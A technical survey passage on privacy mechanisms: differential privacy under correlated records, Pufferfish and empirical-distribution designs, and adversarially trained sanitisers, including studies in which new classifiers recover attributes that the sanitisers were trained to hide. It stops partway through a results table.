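In a hypothetical family of four, either everyone has a disease or nobody does. The hospital publishes its number of cases with Laplace noise at ε = 0.5, so the noise has scale 2. An adversary knows the health of every other patient and thinks there is a 50% chance that the family is ill. The two possible counts differ by 4, and an adversary who guesses the one closer to the published number is right 82% of the time. For a patient whose health is unrelated to anyone else's, the adversary would be right 61%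 of the time. The most revealing outputs make the adversary 88% sure about the family, compared with 62% about the unrelated patient.

Dwork and Naor give a general bound of e^(εc) for a group of c people. They say this may be tolerable for small groups but should fail for large ones, because the release is meant to reveal facts about large groups.

A defender of differential privacy can answer that Bob, one of the four, gains little by withdrawing, because the possible counts would still differ by 3 and the adversary would still be right 76% of the time. Tschantz and colleagues, whose argument Saeidian and colleagues summarise, accordingly interpret differential privacy as a claim about cause and effect. On their reading, it limits what happens because of a person's record, but not everything an adversary can infer from the output.

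That helps Bob decide whether to take part. It is less useful to the hospital, which has to decide whether to publish and could add enough noise to protect whole families. Deleting Bob's record also doesn't remove all of his influence on the data. If he infected his relatives, their records still reflect his illness.

### How much correlated records can leak

In the worst case, a differentially private release leaks nearly as much about a person as publishing their record would. Saeidian, Oechtering and Skoglund prove this in *Evaluating Differential Privacy on Correlated Datasets Using Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2025), using a database of zeros and ones. The first person's value is 0 with probability α. With probability η, everyone else has the same value as the first person. Otherwise, the remaining people's values are equally likely to form any other combination.

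The curator publishes the proportion of ones, adding enough Laplace noise to satisfy ε-differential privacy. As the database grows, the pointwise maximal leakage (PML) about the first person from any output of zero or below approaches ln(1/α), the most that any release could leak about them.

With α, η and ε all equal to 0.1 and 100 other people in the database, their formulas imply that an output of zero or below raises the probability that the first person's value is 0 from 10% to 66%. With 200 others, it rises to 99.6%. If the records were independent, it could rise only to 11%.

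Saeidian and colleagues accept that the correlation in this example may seem pathological, but they note that the limit still holds if η shrinks as the database grows, for example in proportion to 1/n. The revealing outputs then become rarer, falling from about one release in 200 in the case with 200 others to one in 20,000 with 1,000 others and η = 0.001. The theorem shows how revealing an output can be, but a typical output may reveal less.

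A data holder can also create correlation by publishing exact figures, which Kifer and Machanavajjhala note that laws or contracts sometimes require. Suppose a health service with 2,500 clinics has already published the exact difference between each clinic's number of cases and the number at Bob's clinic. It now publishes every clinic's count with Laplace noise at ε = 0.1. The new release is differentially private, because each patient belongs to one clinic. But anyone can use the published differences to turn each noisy count into an estimate for Bob's clinic, then average the estimates. The rounded average equals the exact number of cases there with 92% probability. An adversary who knows which of the clinic's other patients are cases can then work out whether Bob is one.

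### Stating the assumptions: Pufferfish privacy

Pufferfish, Kifer and Machanavajjhala's framework for writing privacy definitions, makes these assumptions explicit. The designer specifies three things:

- The secrets, such as "Bob has cancer".
- The pairs of secrets that an adversary must not be able to tell apart.
- The data distributions to guard against. Each stands for what one possible adversary believes, including any correlations between records.

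A mechanism M satisfies ε-Pufferfish privacy if, for every output ω, every listed pair (s, s′) and every listed distribution θ under which both secrets are possible,

Pr[M(Data) = ω | s, θ] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(Data) = ω | s′, θ],

and the same holds with s and s′ swapped. The probabilities come from the data's randomness as well as the mechanism's. An output can therefore change the odds between the two secrets by a factor of at most e^ε for any adversary on the list.

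The choice of pairs lets the designer hide one fact while allowing a related one to be revealed. If the designer lists "Bob has cancer" and "Bob has AIDS" as a pair, but not "Bob is ill" and "Bob is healthy", the release may reveal that Bob is ill but must hide which disease he has. Kifer and Machanavajjhala warn that if the designer lists only one distribution, the guarantee may fail against any adversary with different beliefs.

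The Wasserstein mechanism, which Song, Wang and Chaudhuri proposed in 2017, adapts the Laplace mechanism to Pufferfish. The designer works out how the true answer would be distributed if s held and if s′ held. They then find the smallest distance W that lets them turn one distribution into the other without moving any probability further than W. The noise scale is the largest W, over all listed pairs and distributions, divided by ε.

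Suppose Bob's family of four doesn't always fall ill together, and the designer knows how many members are ill in each case:

| Family members ill | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If Bob is well | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0% |
| If Bob is ill | 0% | 30% | 40% | 30% |

Turning the first row into the second means moving the 50% at zero. Only 30% fits at one, so the other 20% has to move to two. Nothing has to move more than two places, so W is 2. If every other family follows the same pattern independently, noise of scale 2/ε protects everyone. Ordinary differential privacy would use 1/ε. Protecting any group of four, whatever the correlation, would take 4/ε, so knowing how the disease spreads halves the noise needed.

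Under Pufferfish privacy, the total privacy loss from several releases can exceed the sum of their ε values. Suppose two housemates each support one of three parties, numbered 0, 1 and 2, and all nine combinations of their choices, A and B, are equally likely. One mechanism publishes the remainder when A + B is divided by 3, and another publishes the remainder when A + 2B is divided by 3. Neither output alone changes the probability of any value of A or of B, so each mechanism satisfies Pufferfish privacy with ε = 0 for each person's choice. However, the two outputs together reveal both choices.

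In *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy*, Bai, He and colleagues (2026) say that data holders rarely use such definitions because of this kind of collapse. They prove which extra conditions a mechanism must meet for the values of ε to add up. The example also shows why an incomplete list of adversaries is dangerous, since someone who already knows B can work out A from the first output alone.

Including the data distribution in a privacy definition can also make it too easy to satisfy. *Lowering the cost of anonymization* discusses a definition that compares a mechanism's output with what a simulator could produce without one person's record. If every record has a duplicate, the simulator can restore the missing record from its copy, so publishing the whole database unchanged counts as private.

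*Blowfish Privacy* (He, Machanavajjhala and Ding, 2014) stays closer to differential privacy, extending it with a policy in which the data holder states what must remain secret and what the public may already know about the data.

### What the assumptions buy, and two ways they fail

When a trusted curator publishes large counts, context-free noise has little effect on accuracy. Suppose each person independently has a probability between 30% and 70% of having some trait. To keep the leakage about each person below 0.1, a formula from Saeidian and colleagues requires Laplace noise of scale 6.8 on the count, compared with 10 for differential privacy. Both amounts are negligible for a count in a city of 40,000 people. Even if everyone's probability is assumed to be close to 50%, the most favourable case, the noise is still about half that of differential privacy. The noise reductions that Zhao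 and colleagues found for other sets of questions also vanish as the assumed minimum probability goes to zero.

When each person's device adds the noise, the assumptions can help much more. For example, two devices might report on their owners' choices among four parties. The first reports one of the three parties its owner doesn't support, chosen at random. The second reports its owner's party with probability 1/3 and each of the other three with probability 2/9. If the parties are equally popular, both devices have a PML of ln(4/3).

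| | Names an unsupported party | Favours the true party slightly |
|---|---|---|
| Information per report, parties equally popular | 0.415 bits | 0.025 bits |
| Largest rise in any party's probability, parties equally popular | 1.33 times | 1.33 times |
| The same, if support is 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% | 33 times | 1.49 times |
| The same, under any distribution | no limit | 1.5 times |

The first device conveys about 17 times as much information, so designers who trust their assumptions like mechanisms that rule out some outputs for some inputs. But it does much more harm when the assumed distribution is wrong. If 97% of people support one party and 1% support each of the other three, a report that names the most popular party proves that the owner supports one of the others, and the probability of each rises from 1% to 33%. The second device satisfies local differential privacy with ε = ln 1.5,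 so a wrong assumption can't do much harm.

Laplace noise also has a fallback of this kind. When the curator of the eight-bin histogram wrongly assumes that the bins are equally likely and adds noise of scale 0.45, the release still satisfies differential privacy with ε = 4.4. If records are independent, no output can multiply the probability of any claim about a person by more than about 85. This is a weak guarantee, but the curator can calculate it in advance without knowing the true distribution.

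If all four members of Bob's family in fact share the same health status, noise of scale 2/ε still keeps an adversary's odds from changing by more than a factor of e^(2ε). This fallback limit is useful only when ε is small.

### Estimating the distribution from samples

A designer who doesn't know the data's distribution can estimate it from samples instead of assuming nothing about it. *Privacy Mechanism Design based on Empirical Distributions* (Grosse, Saeidian and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach and adjusts the privacy guarantee for the estimate's likely error.

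The adjustment depends on how fast leakage grows as the true distribution moves away from the assumed one. Take any output, and let q be the highest probability that any input gives it. If the mechanism satisfies ε-PML for the assumed distribution, the output's overall probability is at least e^(−ε)·q. Now suppose the true distribution is at a total variation distance t from the assumed one, which means that turning one into the other requires moving a share t of the probability. This can lower the output's overall probability by at most t·q. The leakage is therefore at most ε′, where

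e^(−ε′) = e^(−ε) − t,

as long as t is below e^(−ε). The device that names an unsupported party reaches this limit. For equally popular parties, e^(−ε) is 0.75. Changing the shares to 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% moves 0.72 of the probability, which leaves 0.03, and 1/0.03 is the factor of 33 in the table.

Grosse and colleagues turn this into a procedure for data with N possible values:

1. Draw m independent samples and record how often each value occurs.
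2. Choose an acceptable failure probability δ, and calculate β = √((2/m)·(ln(2^N − 2) − ln δ)).
3. Form an uncertainty set of all distributions whose absolute differences from the estimate add up to at most β. The true distribution lies in this set with a probability of at least 1 − δ.
4. Design a mechanism that satisfies ε-PML for the estimated distribution.
5. Replace ε with the corrected value ε′ = −ln(e^(−ε) − β/2), which holds for every distribution in the set.

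A designer who has a target for ε′ can work backwards to find the stricter ε that the mechanism needs.

Suppose the samples show four equally popular parties, and δ is one in a billion. For the device that names an unsupported party, the corrected ε′ is 0.44 with 1,000 samples, 0.33 with 10,000 and 0.30 with 100,000. It would be 0.29 if the designer knew the distribution exactly. The same precision takes more samples when the data have more possible values, about 31 times as many for 1,000 values as for four.

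Grosse and colleagues compared the method with local differential privacy using income and sex from the Adult dataset, an extract from the 1994 US census. They coded each attribute as −1 or 1, added Laplace noise to every person's value and kept only the sign of the result. They measured usefulness by the mutual information between the original and final values, averaged over 100 runs. With the same ε and a δ of one in a billion, their method preserved more information about both attributes, and its advantage grew with the number of samples.

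The table applies their formula to income, which is above the $50,000 threshold for about 24% of people in the dataset. The target leakage is ln 2, or about 0.69.

| What the designer knows | Noise scale | Values reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (local differential privacy) | 2.89 | 35% |
| 1,000 samples | 2.31 | 32% |
| 10,000 samples | 2.01 | 30% |
| The exact distribution | 1.86 | 29% |

With 10,000 samples, the seemingly small difference in reversed values gives the final data about 80% more information than under local differential privacy. With fewer than about 190 samples, the estimate is too uncertain to allow any reduction in noise. The gain also shrinks when one value is much more common than the other.

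Part of the gain comes from a weaker guarantee, because the same ε means different things in the two definitions. Noise of scale 2.01 satisfies local differential privacy with ε = 1.0, not 0.69. The guarantee at ε = 1.0 is still a reasonable fallback if the estimate is wrong. Grosse and colleagues also derive the best mechanism for a yes-or-no value under this kind of uncertainty. When the uncertainty set includes every distribution, that mechanism is Warner's randomised response.

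Diaz and colleagues had earlier combined distribution estimates with similar error bounds, but for measures of average leakage, which can miss the worst effects of a wrong distribution. For the device that names an unsupported party, maximal leakage is ln(4/3) whether the parties are equally popular or one has 97% support. This average stays the same because the reports that become more revealing also become rarer. PML, however, rises from ln(4/3) in the first case to ln 33 in the second.

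The failure probability δ in this method is the chance that the samples are misleading, in which case the mechanism may leak too much about everyone who uses it. The calculation treats the mechanism as fixed in advance, but in the Adult experiment, Grosse and colleagues seem to have estimated the distribution from the same records that they then protected, so the noise scale itself could reveal a little about those records. They suggest using public data or setting aside part of a large dataset, and either would avoid this.

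δ also does not cover changes in the population after sampling. Suppose the designer of the party survey has 10,000 samples and expects up to 5% of people to switch parties before the survey. To allow for this, the designer subtracts another 0.05 in the last step, which raises the largest factor from 1.40 to 1.50. But the 5% is a guess, and the designer cannot check whether it is large enough using samples from before the change, however many there are.

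## Mechanisms learned by training against a simulated adversary

A designer can estimate a distribution from samples when the data have few possible values. The number of samples that Grosse and colleagues' procedure needs grows in proportion to the number of values. There are about 10^616 possible 16-by-16-pixel photographs in 256 shades of grey, too many for anyone to estimate how often each one shows a man or a woman.

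Huang and colleagues proposed generative adversarial privacy (GAP), in which the designer trains two neural networks against each other on samples of the data, without first estimating the data's distribution. One network is the sanitiser, which serves as the mechanism. The other is a simulated adversary that tries to guess the private variable from the sanitiser's output.

### The objective

Let g be the sanitiser and h the adversary's rule for guessing Y from the altered data. The adversary's loss ℓ is high when its guess is bad. GAP looks for the solution to

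min over g, max over h of −E[ℓ(h(g(X, Y)), Y)], subject to E[d(g(X, Y), X)] ≤ D.

For any given sanitiser, the maximum is reached by the adversary with the lowest expected loss. The minimum is reached by the sanitiser that makes this lowest loss as high as possible without exceeding the distortion limit D. The sanitiser can use both X and Y, or only X.

If the designer knew the distribution, this would be the same problem as in the section on average leakage. With only a dataset, the designer replaces each expectation with an average over the records and searches over the parameters of the two networks rather than over all possible rules.

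Training needs a loss that changes smoothly. If the adversary's belief that someone is home rises from 60% to 61%, its best guess stays the same, so the 0-1 loss doesn't show whether the change was an improvement. Huang and colleagues therefore train with log-loss and use 0-1 loss only to judge the finished sanitiser.

### The training loop

The two networks take turns:

1. Draw a random batch of records, 200 at a time in Huang and colleagues' experiments.
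2. Run the batch through the current sanitiser.
3. Train the adversary for several rounds to guess Y from the altered records.
4. Keep the adversary fixed and adjust the sanitiser's parameters slightly, in the direction that most increases the adversary's loss.
5. Repeat until the results stop changing.

The adversary gets more rounds than the sanitiser because a sanitiser trained against a weak adversary learns only to beat a weak adversary. But Edwards and Storkey (2015), who trained networks in a similar way in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, found that the sanitising network gets only a faint signal about how to improve if the adversary is too good. It sometimes helped to pause the adversary's training when its accuracy rose above a threshold such as 90%, and to pause the sanitising network's training when the adversary's accuracy fell below a threshold such as 60%. They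 call it "unrealistic" to expect the adversary to reach its best performance in every round, and offer no proof that the process converges.

The fourth step also has to respect the distortion limit. The simpler way is to add a penalty to the sanitiser's loss:

ρ · max(0, average distortion − D).

If D is 4, ρ is 10 and a batch has an average distortion of 4.2, the penalty is 2. Below the limit there is no penalty. The designer raises ρ during training until the penalty for exceeding the limit outweighs any possible gain.

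The other way is the augmented Lagrangian method. Let c be the average distortion plus δ minus D, where δ stands for any unused part of the allowance. The sanitiser's loss then gets the extra terms

(ρ/2)·c² − λ·c,

and after each round the designer replaces λ with λ − ρ·c. If the distortion stays above the limit, c is positive and λ keeps falling, which makes further distortion more expensive. In effect, the method finds the right price for distortion by trial and error, so it doesn't have to rely on an ever larger ρ.

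The penalty method and the augmented Lagrangian method provably reach the right answer when the problem is convex, but training neural networks is not convex. Huang and colleagues used the first for yes-or-no data and the second for continuous data. In the continuous tests, the distortion on new records exceeded the limit by at most about 1.4%.

### A test with a known answer

Huang and colleagues first tried GAP on the two yes-or-no cases from the section on average leakage, where X is 1 either half or three quarters of the time and Y equals X with probability 0.75. They generated 10,000 training records for each, then calculated the accuracy of an ideal adversary who knows both the distribution and the learned mechanism. In the fair-coin case, this accuracy was within about 3 percentage points of the theoretical optimum at every distortion they tried. They describe the results for the other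 case as comparable.

This shows that the training can find a known answer, but the problem was easy. The sanitiser had at most four parameters, one flipping probability for each combination of X and Y. With 10,000 records, a designer could have estimated each combination's frequency to within about half a percentage point by counting, then calculated a nearly optimal mechanism directly.

### Shifting two groups together

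The second test used a Gaussian mixture, in which X follows a different bell curve for each value of Y. Suppose X is a household's evening electricity use, measured from some midpoint, and Y is whether anyone is home. X averages −3 when nobody is home and 3 when someone is, with a standard deviation of 1 either way, and the two cases are equally common. An adversary who sees X and guesses "home" whenever it is positive is right 99.9% of the time. Distortion is the average squared change in X.

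Huang and colleagues limited the sanitiser to shifting X and adding Gaussian noise, because finding the best mechanism without these limits was too hard. A sanitiser without access to Y has to shift every reading by the same amount, which doesn't bring the groups closer together. Its best option is to add noise with variance D, which uses the whole allowance. A sanitiser with access to Y can shift the readings of empty homes up and those of occupied homes down until the two groups overlap.

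The table shows how often the ideal adversary is right. The first two columns of percentages follow from Huang and colleagues' formulas, and the last comes from training a sanitiser with access to Y.

| Distortion limit D | Best without Y | Best with Y | Learned with Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.3% | 96.9% | 97.5% |
| 4 | 91.0% | 81.4% | 81.7% |
| 6 | 87.2% | 70.4% | 72.1% |
| 8 | 84.1% | 56.8% | 56.8% |
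| 9 | 82.9% | 50% | 50% |

At D = 9, the sanitiser can move each group by 3, so both end up centred on zero and the adversary can do no better than guess. The learned sanitiser did almost exactly this, with shifts of 3.00 and hardly any noise. As in the yes-or-no case, someone who already knows the true reading can tell from the altered one whether anyone was home.

The learned sanitisers also adapted to less symmetrical data. When one group was three times as common as the other, the sanitisers moved the rarer group three times as far, because moving a small number of readings a long way adds little to the average distortion. When one group was more spread out, they added noise almost entirely to the narrower one, which made the two groups look more alike.

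The largest gap between learned and optimal accuracy, about 6 percentage points, looks like a failure of training. It occurred with unequal groups at D = 3, where the ideal adversary was right 92.1% of the time instead of 86.5%. That sanitiser shifted the groups less than the one trained at D = 2 and used its larger allowance for noise. Huang and colleagues show that even a simplified version of this problem is non-convex, so training can settle on a poor solution.

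The "optimum" in this comparison is only the best among mechanisms that shift readings and add Gaussian noise. Publishing zero for every household has a distortion of 10 and reduces the adversary to guessing, whereas Gaussian noise with the same distortion leaves the adversary 82% accurate. A constant is useless to the grid operator, but it shows that a mechanism can match the optimum within its family and still protect privacy less well than one outside the family with the same distortion.

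Liao, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Generative Adversarial Representations under Fairness and Censoring Constraints*, extended the test to records with 32 numbers each, using a sanitiser that doesn't know Y. They prove that the best way to divide the noise is to add more to the numbers that reveal most about Y. Suppose a record has two numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. The group averages are −3 and 3 for the first number, and −1 and 1 for the second. With a total noise variance of 6, the best split is 5 for the first and 1 for the second, which leaves the ideal adversary 92.1% accurate, compared with 94.3% for an even split. If the total is 2 or less, all the noise should go to the first number. Their sanitiser, trained on 20,000 records, came within about 0.7 percentage points of the optimum.

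### Faces

Photographs are a harder test because nobody can calculate the optimum. In *Generative Adversarial Privacy*, Huang, Kairouz and colleagues (2018) tried to hide each person's gender in 1,940 grey-scale photographs from GENKI, a collection of face images. They compared two sanitisers. One was a five-layer network that took the photograph and random numbers as input and produced an altered photograph. The other used a three-layer network to turn random numbers into noise, which it then added to the photograph. The adversary was a seven-layer network of a type common in image recognition.

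The adversary became steadily less accurate as the distortion limit rose. The first sanitiser hid gender better than the second at the same distortion. Liao and colleagues suggest that this is because the first could fit its changes to each face, while the second added noise that did not depend on the photograph. Both mostly changed the eyes, nose, mouth, beard and hair.

Liao and colleagues also measured how much useful information survived in another collection of photographs, UTKFace. Their sanitiser compressed each photograph into a short list of features, added noise to them and rebuilt the picture. A classifier identified gender with 94% accuracy in the original photographs but only about 62% in the altered ones, where always guessing "male" would have scored 54.6%. A classifier for ethnicity, which the sanitiser was not designed to hide or preserve, was still more than 74% accurate,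 about 14% below its accuracy on the originals. The average error in estimating age rose from 7.2 to 8.7 years.

At low distortion, the sanitiser smoothed out details of the pictured faces, such as lip colour. At higher distortion, some faces appeared to change gender, and at the highest setting many were too blurred to be useful.

Local differential privacy would protect everything in the photograph, but it would require far more noise. For a picture of 16 by 16 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, the Laplace mechanism would need noise of scale 25.6 on every pixel to reach even ε = 10, which would leave nothing recognisable. GAP leaves a usable face because it is designed to hide only one fact about it.

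### How GAP differs from similar methods

Training one network to defeat another's predictions goes back at least to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work in 1991. Before GAP, *Discriminately Decreasing Discriminability with Learned Image Filters* (2011), by Jacob Whitehill and Javier Movellan, used the GENKI photographs to learn a mask that hides gender but keeps smiles recognisable. The mask's designer has to know in advance that the recipient is interested in smiles. GAP limits the overall distortion instead, so the designer doesn't need to know what the recipient will do with the data. However, a general limit can preserve details that the recipient doesn't need.

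Edwards and Storkey's method, which they call censoring, adds up three quantities, each with a weight the designer chooses: the error in reconstructing the data, the adversary's success, and the error in the recipient's task. The designer can drop the last one if the task isn't known. In one experiment, they trained a network to remove surnames printed over photographs of faces. Some of the training photographs had text and others didn't, and no photograph appeared in both forms.

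Penalising distortion with a weight can give a different result from setting a limit on it. In the Gaussian example, suppose a designer who knows Y minimises the adversary's accuracy plus some weight times the distortion. Whatever the weight, the result is either almost no distortion or the full 9, because each extra unit of distortion tends to reduce accuracy by more than the one before. The designer can get a distortion of 4 only by setting a limit. Huang and colleagues also point out that the earlier censoring networks add no randomness of their own, while GAP learns a random mechanism.

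Jihun Hamm's minimax filters also learn which features to keep and which to remove. The filter compresses the data deterministically, and the designer adds differentially private noise before or after this step. The noise provides a guarantee that doesn't depend on the training, but Huang and colleagues argue that it still reduces accuracy too much because it has to cover the worst case.

GAP also differs from the generative adversarial networks (GANs) that produce synthetic data, such as ContextGAN. In GAP, the second network is trained to guess a secret rather than to spot made-up records, and each output is an altered version of a real person's record rather than a record that belongs to nobody. A grid operator that needs to bill a particular household might be able to use an altered reading, but could not use synthetic data.

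### Replacing the secret with a random one

A sanitiser that only removes information may leave visible signs of the removal. If it blurs the mouth in a photo of a face, the adversary can see that the expression has been hidden, and the blur may differ slightly between people who were smiling and people who weren't. *Adversarial representation learning for synthetic replacement of private attributes* (Martinsson, Listo Zec and colleagues, 2020) adds a second step. After a filter like GAP's has removed the expression, a generator adds a randomly chosen one to the face.

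They tested this on CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities. For each version of the method, they trained a new adversary on altered photographs labelled with the true expression. The table shows how often it correctly classified whether the person was smiling in the original photograph. An accuracy of 50% would be no better than guessing.

| Method | Distortion limit 0.001 | Distortion limit 0.01 | Distortion limit 0.05 |
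|---|---|---|---|
| Filter only | 89.3% | 89.8% | 69.2% |
| Generator only | 90.7% | 91.5% | 78.7% |
| Filter and generator | 88.7% | 83.2% | 54.1% |

Combining the filter and the generator worked best at every limit, but it gave strong protection only at the highest one. The generator did badly by itself because it can leave the photograph unchanged when the random expression matches the real one. An adversary who learns to spot edited photographs can then work out the real expression by assuming that every edit reversed it. The filter prevents this by removing the real expression every time.

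A convincing picture is therefore poor evidence of privacy. At the limit of 0.001, a classifier trained on ordinary photographs detected the painted expression in 82% of the altered ones, yet the adversary trained on altered photographs recovered the real expression in 89% of them. StarGAN, a standard tool for editing faces, also produced pictures that looked natural to people, but adversaries recovered the real expression in about 90% of them.

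A sanitiser that replaces a sensitive attribute can't fully hide it without disturbing related attributes. Lipstick and gender are strongly correlated in CelebA, so when Martinsson and colleagues replaced the lipstick, the apparent gender often changed too.

### Making the adversary unsure

The standard training objective rewards the sanitiser for making the adversary confidently wrong. If someone is smiling, an adversary that gives this a probability of 50% has a log-loss of 1 bit, and one that gives it 1% has a loss of 6.6 bits. The sanitiser therefore does better by making smiling faces look serious and serious faces look as if they are smiling. But if it does this consistently, an adversary can reverse its own answers and cut its loss to 0.01 bits. Further rounds of training should correct the mistake, but only if the adversary adapts as the sanitiser changes.

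In 2019, Roy and Boddeti proposed training the sanitiser to maximise the entropy of the adversary's belief instead, which means making the adversary assign probabilities as close to equal as possible to all the possible answers. The sanitiser is then no longer rewarded for making the adversary confidently wrong. In Martinsson and colleagues' experiments, this change improved the trade-off between privacy and usefulness both for GAP's filter alone and for the filter with a generator.

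Equal probabilities are a poor target when the secret has many possible values and some are much more alike than others. Klein and Nabi (2025), in *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training*, propose focal entropy, which concentrates on the values that are easiest to confuse. For each record, they divide the possible values into a small group that resembles the true one and a large group that doesn't. The sanitiser is trained to even out the adversary's probabilities within each group. They describe the target as giving half the probability to each group, although their printed formula would give 95% to the similar group if it had five members out of 100. This discrepancy doesn't affect the simpler version they use for training, which evens out the probabilities within the groups without fixing the split between them.

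Their network also differs from GAP's in its output. It turns each picture into two lists of numbers, one for the recipient's task and one to absorb the private information. The designer discards the second list, so the recipient gets only the first, instead of an altered picture.

Klein and Nabi tested the method on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes that form 20 broader categories. The recipient should learn the category but not the class. The recipient's accuracy was 70% with ordinary entropy and 82% with focal entropy, while the adversary's was 16% with both.

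The paper gives 1% as the ideal accuracy for the adversary, since there are 100 classes, but no useful method could reach that. Each category contains five classes, so someone who can identify the category 82% of the time and then picks one of its classes at random will be right 16.4% of the time. The adversary therefore seems to have learned little beyond what the recipient needed. Focal entropy may have helped because confusing similar classes mostly hides differences within a category, whereas making all 100 classes equally likely would hide the category too.

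On CelebA, the secret was which of 10,177 celebrities a photograph showed. Focal entropy reduced the adversary's accuracy from 6.1% to below 1%, and the recipient could still identify attributes such as glasses with 90% accuracy.

### What the training guarantees

GAP protects only the attributes that the designer names. A sanitiser trained to hide gender is not trained to hide a person's identity or health, except where these are related to gender. Like the measures it is based on, GAP also protects people only on average, so it can leave a few people fully exposed if it protects the rest well. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that censoring generally doesn't give guarantees as strong as differential privacy's.

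The training covers a single release of each record. In the Gaussian example, a sanitiser that doesn't know Y and adds noise with variance 9 leaves the adversary 83% accurate. If it releases the same reading ten times with fresh noise, the adversary can average the results and be right 98.5% of the time. Differential privacy also weakens with repetition, but the data holder can use its composition rule to calculate by how much. A data holder who uses GAP has to work out the loss of privacy for each mechanism, or train against an adversary who sees all the releases.

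The protection also depends on new data resembling the training data. Suppose a sanitiser has learned to shift empty homes up by 3 and occupied homes down by 3, which hides occupancy completely. If the true averages later move from −3 and 3 to −4 and 4, the shifted groups are centred on −1 and 1, and the adversary's accuracy rises from 50% to 84%. The same change raises accuracy only from 83% to 90% for the sanitiser that only adds noise, because it is fitted less closely to the training data.

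The last condition is that the maximum in the objective must range over every possible adversary. In their 2018 paper, Huang and colleagues state a theorem that, under this condition, GAP with log-loss is equivalent to minimising mutual information, and GAP with 0-1 loss is equivalent to minimising the accuracy of the best possible guess. A real network can represent only some rules for guessing, and training may not find the best of those. If the network does worse than the ideal adversary, the data look safer than they are.

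A simulated adversary can miss all of the leakage. Suppose a report has two yes-or-no entries, all four combinations are equally common, and someone is home exactly when the entries differ. Anyone who sees both entries can tell whether someone is home. But if the simulated adversary can only compute a weighted sum of the entries, its best prediction under log-loss is always 50%. The measured leakage would then be zero, so training against this adversary would not push the sanitiser to change the report.

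This problem didn't arise in the yes-or-no test, because the adversary's two parameters were enough to describe every possible belief about Y. For photographs, nobody knows what the ideal adversary is. Liao and colleagues suggest estimating the mutual information between the secret and the altered data as a separate check. If the true value were near zero, no adversary, however powerful, could learn much about the secret from the altered data, but the estimate also comes from samples and can be too low.

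Klein and Nabi say that no method of this kind can give a guarantee against every unseen attacker. They follow the usual practice of testing the finished output by training a new classifier on it. On CelebA, roughly doubling the size of this classifier raised its accuracy at identifying people only from 0.7% to 0.9%.

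## Whether learned defences survive adversaries they were not trained on

Klein and Nabi's network still protected private information when they tested its output with a new classifier, but many learned defences fail such tests. Defeating a simulated adversary throughout training doesn't show that a defence will defeat others, and researchers who have attacked finished defences with a different adversary have often recovered much of the information that seemed hidden.

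### New adversaries on finished networks

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, ran an influential test of this kind on tweets. They trained a network to turn each tweet into a list of numbers, called a representation, which a classifier used to predict something harmless, such as whether the tweet was cheerful or addressed another user. They also trained a simulated adversary to predict the writer's race, gender or age from the same numbers, and trained the network to make those predictions fail. Each attribute had two equally common groups, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

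After 50 rounds of training on the cheerfulness task, the adversary guessed race with 49.0% accuracy, about the rate expected by chance. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the network and trained a second adversary from scratch on its output, using the same design and data. The second adversary was right 56.0% of the time, and 59.7% of the time on 166,000 tweets that had not been used to train the network.

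The table shows how often a new adversary guessed correctly in each of the four settings. The simulated adversary's accuracy had ended up close to 50% in all four.

| Recipient's task | Hidden attribute | Without censoring | With censoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerfulness | race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Addressing a user | race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Addressing a user | gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Addressing a user | age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

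Censoring removed more than half of the adversary's advantage over guessing in the first row but only about a sixth of it for gender. (The race labels are themselves predictions from location and wording, so they partly measure dialect.)

Elazar and Goldberg call the gap between the two adversaries surprising. It could arise because the network keeps changing while the simulated adversary trains. Suppose the network encodes race as the sign of a single number, positive for one group and negative for the other. Once the simulated adversary has learned this, the network swaps the signs, and the adversary is wrong until it learns the new code. Over the whole of training it may be right only half the time, even though the number always reveals race completely. A new adversary, trained once the network stops changing, only has to learn one fixed code.

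When Elazar and Goldberg attacked the tweets the network had trained on, new adversaries still reached between 58% and 64% accuracy, so the leak cannot be explained only by the network failing on tweets it had not seen. They also found that the tweets whose authors were easiest to classify contained rarer words. Those words may not have appeared often enough in training for the network to learn to hide what they reveal.

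Stronger simulated adversaries helped only a little. Training against five at once lowered the new adversary's accuracy at predicting race from 56.0% to 54.8%, but training against two raised it to 57.4%, and with ten the network couldn't learn its main task. Using larger adversaries or putting more weight on defeating them helped in some settings and hurt in others.

In *Adversarial Learning of Privacy-Preserving Text Representations for De-Identification of Medical Records*, Friedrich, Köhn and colleagues (2019) wanted hospitals to pool training data for software that finds names and other identifying details in medical notes, without sharing the notes themselves. They trained the network that produces the representations together with the recipient's model and the adversary, but none of the resulting representations was resistant enough.

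Learned defences can still fail against adversaries they were not trained on. Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026), in *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, trained a network to predict the age of mice from gene activity while hiding other attributes of the samples from a simulated adversary. A simple classifier trained afterwards could still recover those attributes, though mostly less well as they gave the simulated adversary more weight.

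### Undoing the censoring

An adversary can do more than train a new classifier. *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes* (Song and Shmatikov, 2019) studies services that split a model between the user's phone and a server. The phone runs the first part and is supposed to censor the resulting representation before sending it to the server, which runs the rest.

In one test, the server needed to know whether a photograph showed an indoor or outdoor scene, and the secret was which of 365 types of scene it showed. Song and Shmatikov's attack assumes that the adversary has some photographs with known scene types and can run them through the phone's part of the model. It works as follows:

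1. Train a separate, uncensored network to recognise scene types in the raw photographs.
2. Run the same photographs through the phone's part of the model to get their censored representations.
3. Train a translator that turns each censored representation into the features that the uncensored network computes for the same photograph.
4. Train a classifier to guess the scene type from the translated features.

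The adversary then intercepts a user's censored representation, translates it and classifies the result. The table compares this with a direct attack, which trains a classifier on the censored representations without translating them. Random guessing would score 1.4%, according to Song and Shmatikov.

| Censoring method | Indoor or outdoor, accuracy | Scene type, direct attack | Scene type, with translation |
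|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.4% | 31.0% | |
| Simulated adversary | 90.8% | 12.6% | 19.7% |
| Penalty on mutual information | 89.8% | 2.3% | 3.1% |

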